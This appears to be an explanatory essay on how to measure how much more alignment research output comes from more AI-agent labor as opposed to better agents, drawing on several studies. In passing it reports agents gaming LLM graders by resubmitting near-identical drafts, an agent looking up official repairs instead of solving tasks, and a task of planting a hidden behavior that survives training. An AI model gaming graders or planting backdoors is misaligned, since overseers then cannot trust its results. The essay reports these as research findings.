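# Telling more agent labor from better agents when measuring how an alignment agenda responds to labor

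## Labor elasticity and automated research runs

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. An alignment agenda is a line of research on one problem in that field. In weak-to-strong supervision, for instance, researchers look for ways to train a strong model when only a weaker teacher is available to correct it, because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. People who fund or run an agenda would like to know how much faster it would progress with more labor.

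Economists express the answer as an elasticity. The labor elasticity of an agenda is the percentage rise in its research output from 1 percent more labor of the same quality, while all other inputs stay fixed. For larger changes it works as an exponent. With an elasticity of 0.3, doubling the labor multiplies output by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, and ten times the labor roughly doubles output. Getting ten times the output from labor alone would take more than 2,000 times the labor. With an elasticity of 0.7 it would take about 27 times. (All of this assumes that the elasticity stays the same over the whole range, which it probably does not.)

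Output here means how quickly some measure of the state of the art improves. One natural measure for weak-to-strong supervision is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak teacher and a fully supervised strong model that a method closes. PGR cannot exceed 1, so an agenda that has reached 0.6 cannot double its score however many people join. An elasticity computed from raw scores will therefore shrink near that limit for reasons unrelated to labor.

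Research labor used to come only from people, but research agents now do some of the work. These are AI models that propose ideas, run experiments and revise them with little human direction. They should make labor elasticity easier to measure, because an experimenter can start ten copies of an agent on the same problem and stop them all at the same time. But the agents change from one study to the next, and writing down how labor turns into progress helps show why that matters.

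### The idea-production function

A production function takes the quantity of each input and returns the total value produced. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses one to work out how much AI tools speed up researchers whose coding improves more than the rest of their work. For AI research as a whole, the economists Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

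dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

- A is the quality of current methods, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. Whitfill and Wu have AI algorithms in mind. For an alignment agenda, A would be the quality of the best known technique.
- θ (theta) is a scale factor for how much progress a unit of effort yields.
- φ (phi) sets how past progress affects further progress. Below 1, each further percent of improvement takes more effort than the last. Above 1, it takes less.
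- K is research compute, the processors that experiments run on, and L is cognitive labor.
- F combines the two into effective research effort. It has constant returns, so doubling both K and L doubles the effort.
- λ (lambda) is the parallelization penalty. At 1 there is no penalty, and doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. Below 1, it less than doubles it.

The equation goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives it in growth-rate form and describes lambda as the returns to effort at any given instant. Phi and lambda both produce diminishing returns. If twenty agents work side by side for a week, some of them will try the same thing, which is the effect lambda measures, whereas one agent working alone for twenty weeks has diminishing returns because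 the easy ideas run out, which is the effect phi measures. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, warns that experiments need careful design to tell these effects apart.

Lambda also differs from the labor elasticity, though people often treat them as the same number. If compute stays fixed, 1 percent more labor raises F by less than 1 percent. The simplest form of F is Cobb-Douglas, K^γ · L^(1−γ), where each exponent is the elasticity of effort with respect to that input. The labor elasticity of progress is then (1−γ) · λ. With a lambda of 0.5 and a labor exponent of 0.6, it is 0.3, as in the example above. In other forms of F, fixed compute can limit the gains from labor more or less than this, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates support opposite conclusions about how readily labor replaces compute, depending on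 the model.

### More workers, faster workers, better workers

Whitfill and Wu treat labor as uniform, with no differences in skill or speed, and list this as a limitation of their analysis. The simplification is tolerable for human staff, but AI researchers can change in number, speed and quality at once, and these changes belong in different places in the equation. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* cites one estimate that a million-fold improvement might consist of a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable.

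The parallelization penalty applies to adding workers. Trammell notes that in ordinary production, doubling a factory's inputs at least doubles its output, since the factory can do the same thing twice, but two research teams that do the same thing make only one discovery between them. More researchers therefore help only as far as someone can split the work into different useful pieces, run them in parallel and combine the results. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and adding people can't remove that wait. AI copies have an advantage here because they can share code, logs and context without months of onboarding. But their biases are highly correlated, so a hundred copies tend to favour the same ideas, a weakness Trammell considers severe at present.

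Faster workers avoid most of the penalty. Suppose every worker runs s times as fast while the processors keep their old pace. Each hour of the workers' own time then comes with 1/s as much experiment compute, but is otherwise unchanged. In outside time, the rate of progress goes from F(K, L)^λ to s · F(K/s, L)^λ, leaving out θ and A. Constant returns mean that F(K/s, L) equals F(K, sL)/s, so the new rate is s^(1−λ) · F(K, sL)^λ. The second factor is the rate that s times as many workers would have achieved at the original speed. Speeding up the workers is therefore better than adding workers by a factor of s^(1−λ), whatever the share of compute.

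With the numbers used before, doubling the headcount multiplies progress by 1.23, and doubling the workers' speed multiplies it by 1.74. Progress would fully double only if the experiments also ran twice as fast. Even 1.74 is somewhat too high, because the derivation assumes that workers can divide up compute however they like, but a week-long training run takes a week no matter how fast the workers think.

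Better agents are harder to account for than additional ones. In a forum discussion of the paper, Whitfill suggested writing effective labor as a general function of the number of human researchers, the number of AIs a lab can run and the quality of the AIs it has trained, but left the form of that function open. *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation by Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), specifies part of it. In that model, larger training runs widen the set of tasks that AI can do at all, while more runtime compute puts more "digital workers" on the tasks already within reach. A weaker model can manage some harder tasks by using more runtime compute on each, so capability and labor trade off, but only up to a limit beyond which no number of copies can do the task.

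Quality can also work through θ, by raising what each experiment yields. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) separates coding skill, which lets a project implement its experiments faster, from research taste, the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. When compute is scarce, better taste still helps because it gets more out of the same number of runs, but extra coding labor brings diminishing returns.

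### What people have proposed for lambda

In forum debates, AI forecasters' central guesses for λ have ranged from 0.4 to about 0.55. The forecaster who offered 0.4 added that there was little evidence to pin it down. Much of the argument relies on thought experiments. At 0.4, a thousand researchers are worth one researcher running at 16 times normal speed, which a critic found hard to believe, but they are also worth a hundred researchers at 2.5 times normal speed, which the critic found reasonable. The two sides also came to suspect that they were discussing different quantities. One may have meant only the loss from working in parallel (λ in the notation above), while the other also included compute bottlenecks ((1−γ) · λ). This could explain the whole disagreement, since a λ of 0.55 with a labor exponent of 0.7 gives 0.39.

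A single exponent may not describe how research progress responds to labor at every scale. The forum post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares imaginary companies that differ in the number, speed and quality of their staff. It assumes an exponent of about 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees but 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. With those values, the fiftyfold expansion speeds up progress by a factor of 3.2, hardly more than the 3.1 from the fivefold expansion. Trammell goes further and argues that at any moment there is a limit to how much research effort can make use of the existing tools, and that beyond it more researchers add nothing until the tools improve.

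The best data behind these guesses come from computer chess. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Epoch AI's survey of estimation methods, fits the equation to 255 usable measurements of the progress of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. The fit gives a lambda of 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.55. *GATE* anchors its central value of 0.4 "weakly" to this result and describes it as an estimate for human labor. But the input in the Stockfish series is the number of tests the project's testing platform completed per day. Testing a proposed change is an experiment, so this input is closer to K than to L. The survey also leaves open whether contributors ran more tests when progress looked promising, which would bias the estimate.

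The survey does measure research input by people in some cases, but those estimates are too imprecise to use. For the United States economy from 1948 to 2014, it finds a lambda of 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82. The estimate is imprecise because the number of researchers and productivity rose together, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data carry about as much information on lambda as three independent years would. For computer vision, with the number of publishing authors as the input, the central estimate is 1.41 and the 90 percent interval runs from 0.29 to 6.0. That estimate comes from updating a deliberately vague assumption on one average growth rate.

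Economic studies of whole countries have found a larger penalty. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled the published estimates and found an average elasticity of around 0.2. Estimates tend to be higher in studies that measure research input by labor, and the paper found some sign of publication bias. No one knows how well the average applies to a few dozen agents working on one alignment problem.

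So a defensible range for lambda is something like 0.2 to 0.7, and the forum's 0.4 to 0.55 is informed opinion from the middle of it. Ten times the workers, with ten times the compute, would give 1.6 times the progress at the low end and 5 times at the high end. The forum post *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* reports that lowering lambda from 0.7 to 0.1 in one forecasting model of AI takeoff delayed full automation by five years under best-guess settings and by two years under aggressive ones. None of these numbers comes from AI agents doing alignment research. Their lambda could be higher than that of human teams because agents coordinate easily, or lower because they think alike.

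### What an automated run consists of

A research agent works in a loop. It proposes an idea, writes and runs a program to test it, gets back a score or an error message, and then revises the idea or replaces it. It keeps going until time or money runs out.

Much of that time is spent waiting. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a system that predicts how a machine-learning experiment will turn out, so that an agent can skip some of its runs. Programs that the system predicted would succeed, most of them attempts to improve earlier work, took a median of 115 seconds to run. Those it predicted would fail usually crashed within a few seconds. Programs that time out cause the longest delays, because they occupy the machine for the full time limit and block the search until then. Counts of agent labor usually include such waiting. *CompCert4Lean* (2026), which used parallel coding agents to port a verified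 C compiler to the proof language Lean, added up each agent's runtime, including tool use and waiting, and reported 107.9 agent-hours on the decision about how to handle floating-point numbers. An agent-hour here is one agent running for one hour of clock time.

Automated studies can differ in labor, capability, scaffold and experiment compute. Labor is the number of agent-hours. Capability is how good the underlying model is, regardless of how long it runs or how many copies run. The scaffold is the software around the model: its prompts, tools and memory, any forum where agents share results, and the rules for choosing what to try next. Experiment compute is the processors that train and test the systems under study, not those that run the agents.

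Labor and experiment compute are L and K in the equation. Capability affects θ and how much each hour of L is worth. The scaffold can affect almost any term. A filter like the one in *MLE-World* frees machine time for other experiments without changing the model or the labor hours, while a good shared forum raises λ by stopping agents from repeating one another's work. If labor, compute, capability and scaffold all change between two studies, as they tend to when the studies are a few months apart, a better result in the later study could be due to any or all of them. Anthropic's two studies of what it calls automated alignment researchers (AARs) have this problem.

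How a funder can speed up an agenda depends on whether its gains came from more labor or from better agents. If the agenda responds strongly to labor, a funder can speed it up now by running more copies of an existing model or hiring more people. If most of the gain came from a better model, extra copies would largely repeat each other's experiments, and the agenda has to wait for better researchers. Waiting is awkward in alignment because those researchers may be the systems the agenda was supposed to make safe.

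Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* takes an extreme form of the pessimistic view of labor. If compute is the bottleneck, every experiment slot should go to the best available idea, so a digital researcher whose ideas are no better than the best human's is not worth running at all. This is too strong as a general rule because, as Whitfill and Wu point out, more labor can also go into designing and selecting experiments more carefully, so that fewer or smaller ones are enough. The size of this effect should be measured for each agenda with the model, scaffold and experiment compute held fixed.

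## How a better model passes for more labor

Suppose a funder collects a dozen studies of research agents and plots each study's output against its agent-hours on logarithmic axes. The points rise to the right, so the funder fits a straight line and takes its slope as the labor elasticity, since slopes on such a plot are elasticities. But the studies with more agent-hours are mostly the recent ones, which also had better models and software, so the funder has attributed all of the improvement to labor.

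### Deriving the bias

The simplest equation that keeps the three influences apart is:

log(output) = a + e · log(labor) + k · capability + s · scaffold

Here a is a constant and e is the labor elasticity. The coefficients k and s give the rise in log output from one more unit of capability or of scaffold quality. (Neither has a natural unit, but any scale on which the effects add up will do. Experiment compute would enter as one more term of the same kind.)

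When someone fits a line to labor alone, the least-squares slope is the covariance of log output with log labor, divided by the variance of log labor. Substituting the equation for log output splits that covariance into one piece per term. The constant contributes nothing and the labor term contributes e times the variance, so if the remaining noise is unrelated to labor, the result is:

fitted slope = e + k · d_c + s · d_s

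The factor d_c is the covariance of capability with log labor, divided by the variance of log labor. It measures how much higher capability tends to be in studies where log labor is one unit higher, and d_s measures the same for the scaffold. Statisticians call the two extra terms omitted-variable bias. Each term is zero if its variable is uncorrelated with log labor or has no effect on output, though the latter is hard to believe for either variable.

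With only two studies, the estimated elasticity is the change in log output divided by the change in log labor. In an invented example, the earlier study used 100 agent-hours, the later one used 800, and the true elasticity is 0.30. The extra labor multiplies output by 8^0.30, or 1.87. The later study also used a new model, which would have raised output by 40 percent with no extra labor. Output therefore rises by a factor of 1.87 × 1.40 = 2.61, and an estimate based only on hours and output gives log 2.61 / log 8 = 0.46. The new model accounts for the extra 0.16, which is log 1.40 / log 8.

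An error of that size matters for a budget. A funder who believed the elasticity was 0.46 would pay for 11 times the original labor to triple output. If the true elasticity were 0.30, that much labor would only double output, and tripling output would take 39 times the original labor.

The bias changes sign, making the estimate too low, when newer studies use fewer agents, as they may if a better model needs less help. Suppose the later study had the same new model but an eighth of the labor. Output falls to 1.40 / 1.87 = 0.75 of its old level, and the estimate is 0.14, less than half the true value. If labor only halves, the better model more than makes up for the loss. Output rises by 14 percent and the estimate becomes −0.19, which would mean that removing half the agents sped up the research.

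Small changes in labor produce the worst estimates because the model's contribution is divided by the logarithm of the labor ratio. With 25 percent more labor and the same new model, the estimate would be 1.81.

If capability keeps rising in step with labor, running more studies makes the estimated slope more precise without correcting its bias. Adding a measure of capability to the regression helps only if some studies gave a good model little labor or a poor model a lot. Otherwise the regression can't separate the two effects, which is also why the estimate for the United States economy was so imprecise.

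### Anthropic's two studies

The best-known results on automated alignment research come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues put nine agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6, to work on weak-to-strong supervision. The agents had to find better ways to train a strong student model on a weak teacher model's fallible labels. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The models' main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. The models were small enough that each training run took less than two hours.

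Each agent had its own isolated workspace, with code for training models and for the methods that people had already tried. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction but no workflow. The workspaces contained no correct labels. An agent could test an idea as often as it liked by sending its predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR score.

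Two of the authors had first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. (Nine agents running without a break for five days would have used 1,080 hours. The average agent ran for 89, a little under four days.)

The August 2026 study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, instead tested whether agents could train bad behavior out of a model. It covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (deferring to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one small open model that showed the behavior. A run ended after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores stopped improving.

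Every method the agents proposed was a program that trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single H200, a data-center processor. An evaluator then tested the trained model on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the training had closed, a share called the headroom closed. It then took the geometric mean of these shares. It disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. Another benchmark, which the agents never saw, served as a held-out test.

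The scaffold was more elaborate than in April. Before the search began, four other agents surveyed the literature. Each new attempt started in a fresh session, with a memory file of what the agent had already tried. The agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training anything, and a separate model then checked the code against the rules. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the safety gap, depending on the failure.

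| | Wen and colleagues, April 2026 | Chen and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Agents per problem | 9 | 5 |
| Agent-hours per problem | 800 | up to 240 |
| Problems in the main runs | 1 | 10 |
| Task | Train a strong model from a weak teacher's labels | Train one bad behavior out of a model |
| Models under study | One student of 4 billion parameters | Five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters |
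| Experiment compute | Training runs of under 2 hours | About 30 minutes on one H200 per method |
| Scaffold | Forum, shared code, assigned directions, no set workflow | Literature survey, forum, leaderboard, fresh sessions, written plans, code checks |
| Metric | PGR | Geometric mean of headroom closed |
| Cost per agent-hour | $22, for model fees and training | $4, for model fees only |

### Why the pair gives no elasticity

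The change of model may be the smallest problem here. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* describes Opus 4.7 and 4.8 as small gains over Opus 4.6, and Anthropic called the step from 4.7 to 4.8 "modest but tangible". If the newer model had made the agents 5 percent more productive and nothing else had changed, the bias would be about 0.04. But a small gain on general benchmarks can be a larger one in research, where an agent has to keep a long series of decisions on track, and nobody ran Opus 4.6 on the August tasks to measure the difference.

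Whether labor rose or fell depends on how one counts it. It fell from 800 agent-hours to at most 240 per problem, but the study covered ten problems, so the total rose to as many as 2,400. If one treats PGR and headroom closed as the same quantity, hours per problem give an elasticity of 0.01 for the alignment failure with the best result (96 percent) and 1.09 for the one with the worst (26 percent). Total hours give −0.01 and −1.20.

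The two scores are different quantities, so an August score can't be converted into a PGR. Ordinary training on correct labels gives a PGR of 1, but a score of 1 in August requires perfect marks on every benchmark, which may be impossible in half an hour of training. The geometric mean also penalizes uneven progress. A method that closes 80 percent of the headroom on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third scores 0.40, while the ordinary average is 0.57.

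August's stopping rule would cause a problem even with a common metric. A run could end once its scores stopped improving, so the number of hours depended partly on the results. An easy problem that the agents solved in a day would show few hours and a high score, while a hard problem on which they kept making small gains would show many hours and a low score. Plotting such runs together could make labor look useless or even harmful.

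Measuring labor in dollars would be no more reliable, because the April and August figures cover different costs. April's $18,000 includes training the models under study, while August's $4 an hour does not. At the August rate, $18,000 would buy 4,500 agent-hours, which makes the price of agent labor appear to have fallen by more than four fifths in four months. The change in accounting probably explains much of that apparent fall, since The Decoder reports steep price increases for the newer Opus models.

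Comparing only runs with the same model removes the k term, but in the August study the task and compute still differ as much as before, so the comparison doesn't give a clean elasticity. Besides the main runs, Chen and colleagues ran two larger searches in which twelve Opus 4.8 agents worked for seven days, or 2,016 agent-hours per search, 8.4 times the maximum in a main run. But those agents trained models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, with eight processors per agent, and tried to fix ten behaviors at once under a different scoring formula.

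### The comparison with human researchers

April's headline result also compares two amounts of work on the same task with the same metric, but an elasticity calculated from it is meaningless because it depends on whether the work is counted in hours or days. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours. The agents put in about seven times as much and got 4.2 times the PGR, which gives a believable elasticity of 0.73. Counting in days instead, with 14 for the researchers and 45 for the agents, gives 1.23.

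Labor elasticity measures how an agenda responds to more labor of the same quality, but here one kind of worker replaced another. The equation puts the whole difference between a person and Claude Opus 4.6 into the capability term, and nobody knows how large that difference is or whether it is positive. The two groups also had different jobs, since the researchers were tuning four existing methods to get a fair baseline, while the agents were free to invent new ones.

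The agents also started with the code for the baseline methods, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes their work as five further days after the researchers' seven, with the human result plotted at hour zero. The agents' 0.97 is therefore partly a product of the human week before it. Measuring what the agents added would require knowing what two people would have achieved with five more days, or with 800 more hours.

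August's comparison with people is even further from measuring an elasticity. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea and never saw a score. The agents could test a method, read the result and try again, about 150 times in a typical run. So the people put in less labor and ran no experiments of their own, and Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison.

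### What the April curve does measure

The April study also plots PGR against cumulative agent-hours for the nine agents. Every point on that curve comes from the same model, scaffold and task. Because capability and scaffold are constant, both bias terms are zero, and none of the curve's slope comes from a better model.

The slope still measures the return to letting a team run longer, which isn't the labor elasticity a funder needs. There were nine agents throughout, and the hours added up because time passed. The point at 400 cumulative hours describes nine agents after roughly two days, and doesn't show how far four agents would have got in four days, or eighteen in one. The return to running longer includes the benefit of building on earlier results and the slowdown from running out of easy ideas. The parallelization penalty affects the curve's height everywhere, but it can't be isolated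 using one curve for one team size.

Each additional hour also brought more training runs, so the curve combines labor with experiment compute. Its two published endpoints can't be used to calculate a slope, because the curve starts at 0.23 with zero agent-hours, and zero has no logarithm. One would have to read scores off the middle of the curve instead, before PGR nears its ceiling.

A second curve in the same study indicates how large the scaffold term can be. Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without assigning them different starting directions. That team's PGR was almost three times the human baseline, or a little under 0.69. The assigned directions, a few vague sentences in each agent's instructions, therefore raised PGR by a factor of about 1.4, as much as the new model did in the invented case. At an elasticity of 0.30, the same gain would take three times the labor. If a later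 study had introduced those sentences along with more agents, readers would probably have attributed the whole gain to the added agents.

### A rerun in which nothing seemed to change

Confounding can also hide an effect. Arcadia Impact describes a possible case in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Its alignment team runs groups of Claude agents on research tasks and studies their logs. In this task, the agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions on AI safety were spreading to the researchers who use it. Language models graded the drafts. In the original 6-hour run, the agents soon gave up on research and resubmitted nearly identical drafts, hoping to get a better grade by luck. The researchers stepped in several times, without lasting success.

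For the rerun, the team replaced Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, extended the run to 16 hours, stopped intervening and changed the number of agents. According to the post, "This didn't really change anything". The agents again resubmitted the same text, and in both runs they found the same unusual piece of evidence, the share of code that Claude had contributed to a popular testing tool.

This doesn't necessarily mean that labor makes no difference, because the changes may have had opposing effects. The longer run should have helped, but the new model was probably somewhat weaker. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives Fable 5 a score of 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates models' overall ability, whereas Chen and colleagues put an early version of Opus 4.8 at 158. The loss of human guidance may also have hurt, though the agents had mostly ignored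 it.

The post does not give the number of agents in either run, but Arcadia Impact's teams usually have four to six. With teams of that size, the rerun had between 1.8 and 4 times the labor of the original. At an elasticity of 0.30, that alone would have raised output by 19 to 52 percent, and a 16 to 34 percent loss from the other changes would have cancelled the gain. An elasticity of zero with no other losses would produce the same result.

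The grading could hardly have revealed a difference of this size anyway, since one grader gave the same text 5.75 one time and 3.0 another. The verdict is about how the agents behaved, and the simplest explanation is probably that agents in both runs found that resubmitting drafts raised their scores more than research did, so they spent extra hours on more resubmissions. Useful output may well be insensitive to labor on a task with that weakness, but this is weak evidence about agendas where the score is harder to game.

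Arcadia Impact also reran a different task with one fewer agent and everything else unchanged, which is the right design for isolating the effect of labor. The task was to plant a hidden behavior in a model so that later training would not remove it, and the agents behaved much as before. But removing one agent from a team of four to six cuts labor by only 17 to 25 percent. At an elasticity of 0.30, that would reduce output by 5 to 8 percent. The official metric could not have shown even that drop, because the agents reached its maximum almost immediately in both runs.

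## What counts as agent labor, and how to keep compute out of it

Removing one agent from a team of five cuts labor by a fifth only if the other four work as much as before. If all five were queueing for the same machines, the remaining four may wait less, and the team may run almost as many experiments. To measure a labor elasticity, an experimenter therefore has to choose a unit of labor and keep experiment compute from changing when labor does.

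### Units of labor

The simplest unit is the run, one complete attempt at the problem. Ten runs are ten times the labor of one if they share a model, a time limit and a stopping rule. After a model upgrade, the same number of runs can involve much less labor, because the new model may finish in one day instead of five. Counting agents has the same weakness and also leaves out how long each agent works.

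Agent-hours account for how long agents work. As long as the model and the type of experiment stay the same, an hour contains roughly the same mix of thinking and waiting, so twice the hours is about twice the labor, but a new model changes the mix. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent up to ten hours on one GPU (a type of processor used to train AI models) to improve a small language model. Under this same time limit, fees ranged from under $35 to about $910 per run, depending on the agent's model.

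A research iteration is one proposal, one experiment and one result, so holding iterations fixed also fixes the number of experiments. The iteration count therefore reflects compute more than labor, as the count of Stockfish tests does. A newer model may think ten times as long before each experiment without changing the count.

Tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, are the closest measure of thought, and a waiting agent uses none. But which tokens we count matters, because an agent rereads its growing history at every step, mostly as cached text, which is billed at a lower price. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) compared two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex used more uncached tokens at every setting, yet its median cost was $0.60, compared with $4.19 for Claude Code, because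 most of Claude Code's bill came from cached text. More tokens reliably produced longer programs, but not better results.

Team size also affects how much labor a given number of tokens represents. In *ENPIRE* (2026), where coding agents trained robots, agents in larger teams spent more of their time summarizing one another's work. A fixed number of tokens is therefore a fixed amount of labor only if the model, its settings and the amount of coordination stay the same.

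Total spending is a poor measure of any one input because money can buy all of them. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for research agents, gives each agent a single budget to divide among all the services it uses, so varying that budget measures the return to resources in general. *EverMine* (2026), a study of agents that search for trading signals, instead sets separate limits on model fees, processor time, output tokens and several other resources, with no exchange rates between them. Model fees alone are also a poor guide when comparing different models. In *PostTrainBench*, Qwen3 Max cost $910 and scored 7.4, about the same as the untrained models' 7.5, while GPT-5.2 cost under $35 and scored 21.4. Spending on inference (running the agents' model) tracks labor only while the model and its prices stay the same.

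Converting a new model's labor into units of the old model's may be possible, but the conversion rate is too uncertain for correcting an elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats effective AI labor as inference compute times a power of capability. The estimates it cites imply that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is equivalent to 16 to 35 percent more inference compute. The three-point gap between the models in Arcadia Impact's rerun would then be equivalent to between 1.6 and 2.5 times the compute. That range also combines two studies of different tasks and model generations.

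No exchange rate between models can account for tasks that only the better model can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) and *GATE* both model this effect separately. It is safer to measure labor within one model and treat the upgrade as a separate variable.

### The Athanor campaign

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of a research campaign by four agents. Each agent ran Claude Opus 5.5 and had a server with eight GPUs. Their task was to turn a raw 4-billion-parameter language model into a general assistant. The work follows the same loop of proposing, training and testing as an alignment agenda, though it isn't one. In 104 hours the agents raised the model's average score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the assistant the model's developer had released. On a held-out test, the agents' model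 scored 48.2 and the developer's scored 47.9.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Agent-hours | about 416 |
| Time working (reasoning or using tools) | 9%, or about 37 hours |
| Time reasoning | 3.6%, or 15 hours |
| Time waiting for jobs | 87% |
| Calls to the agents' model | 8,243 |
| Jobs run | 500 |
| Input tokens written to the cache | 29.8 million |
| Input tokens read from the cache | 4.5 billion |
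| GPU time | 3,086 hours, about $10,800 |
| Agents' inference | $1,074, or 9% of total cost |

An average agent-hour contained about two minutes of reasoning and came with 7.4 GPU-hours. It cost about $2.60 in inference and $26 in GPU time. Agents spent most of the hour waiting, because an agent's turn took 4 seconds at the median, a full evaluation 26 minutes and a reinforcement-learning job 1.6 hours.

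So much idle time does not by itself distort an elasticity. If every agent-hour contains two minutes of reasoning, doubling the hours doubles the reasoning too, and the percentages agree. The units give different answers when the amount of reasoning per hour changes:

elasticity per agent-hour = elasticity per token × log(token ratio) / log(hour ratio)

Suppose the elasticity per token is 0.30 and the four agents had reasoned for twice as long before the same 500 jobs, using twice the tokens. Output would rise by 23 percent. Reasoning time would go from 15 hours to 30, raising agent-hours from 416 to 431, or 3.6 percent, so the elasticity per agent-hour would be 5.9. If the agents did the extra thinking while other jobs were running, agent-hours would not rise, and the elasticity per agent-hour would not be finite.

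Suppose instead that eight agents had shared the original four agents' GPUs. Agent-hours double, but the agents mostly run when results arrive, and the GPUs can't produce results much faster than before. If tokens rise by only 20 percent and the elasticity per token is still 0.30, output rises by 5.6 percent and the elasticity per agent-hour is 0.08.

Zhou and colleagues ran the campaign once, with one team size, so it gives no labor elasticity. They do report progress against total cost. The best score reached about 50 after $1,100 and about 60 after $2,400, and the team's final model, which scored 66.1 under the rules used during the campaign, came after about $10,300. The elasticity of the raw score with respect to cost is therefore 0.23 over the first interval and 0.07 over the second. But more than 90 percent of the money went on GPUs, so these figures mainly measure the response to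 compute. They also fall partly because the team was running out of new ideas. In the last two days, no step leading to the final model brought in new training data.

### Reasoning effort

Many AI models have a setting for how much they reason before they act. Raising it looks like more labor because the same model uses more tokens, but it also looks like better labor because it can change what the agent decides to do.

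*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) varied this setting for eight models on four benchmarks while keeping the tasks, prompts and scaffold fixed. On the software repairs that GPT-5.6-sol completed at every setting, moving from low to the highest effort raised the average number of model calls from 14.7 to 28.4 and the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24. Across all models and benchmarks, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, even on tasks that the model solved at every setting.

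The agents also worked differently at higher effort. GPT-5.6-sol looked up the official repair in the project's history on 16 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at the highest effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the highest effort fell from 77 to 59 percent. Part of the benefit of extra effort had therefore come from looking up the repair instead of working it out.

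An agent can also do more work when it reasons less. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6-luna made 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

Counting agent-hours can miss a change in effort. In *PostTrainBench*, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 13.8 at medium effort and 17.8 at high effort under the same ten-hour limit. Someone counting the hours allowed would attribute the whole gain to agent quality, while someone counting tokens would attribute at least some of it to labor.

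The cleanest solution is to treat the effort setting as part of the worker's description and keep it fixed while the number of agents or hours changes. To study effort, an experimenter can compare one agent at high effort with several at low effort that use the same total number of tokens. If the single agent does better, higher effort has provided a benefit that extra agents can't. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) analyses this choice theoretically and uses a separate exponent for the returns to strengthening one agent. Equal tokens are not quite equal labor, because several agents may duplicate work that one would do once.

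The Athanor agents all ran at extra-high effort. Their 15 hours of reasoning are therefore not comparable with 15 hours at a lower setting.

### Three ways to supply experiment compute

Fixed-model scaling, in which an experimenter adds agents or hours without changing the model, removes the bias caused by differences in capability but not the bias caused by compute. Each agent in *Athanor* had eight GPUs, and each worker in *AIRA_2* (2026) has one, so doubling the number of agents in either also doubles the compute.

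If each added agent comes with its own GPU, doubling the number of agents also doubles compute. Doubling both inputs raises progress by a factor of 2^λ, so this design estimates λ, the parallelization penalty, instead of the labor elasticity. With the earlier example values, a λ of 0.5 and a labor exponent of 0.6, the estimate is 0.5, while the labor elasticity is 0.3. A funder who used this estimate to plan for more agents without more GPUs would expect doubling the agents to raise progress by 41 percent, but the actual increase would be 23 percent.

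With **a fixed pool of GPUs**, more agents share the same machines, so the result is the labor elasticity itself, which is (1−γ) · λ in the Cobb-Douglas case. Dividing it by the estimate from the first design gives the labor exponent, which in this example is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The pool should include only experiment compute.

*RSI Arena* (2026) has the right kind of cluster, though its agents compete and there are always ten of them. They share 64 GPUs through queues, and each can use up to 16 at a time. A cap like that can bring the confound back. Two agents could use at most 32 GPUs and four could use all 64, so the larger team would have twice the compute available.

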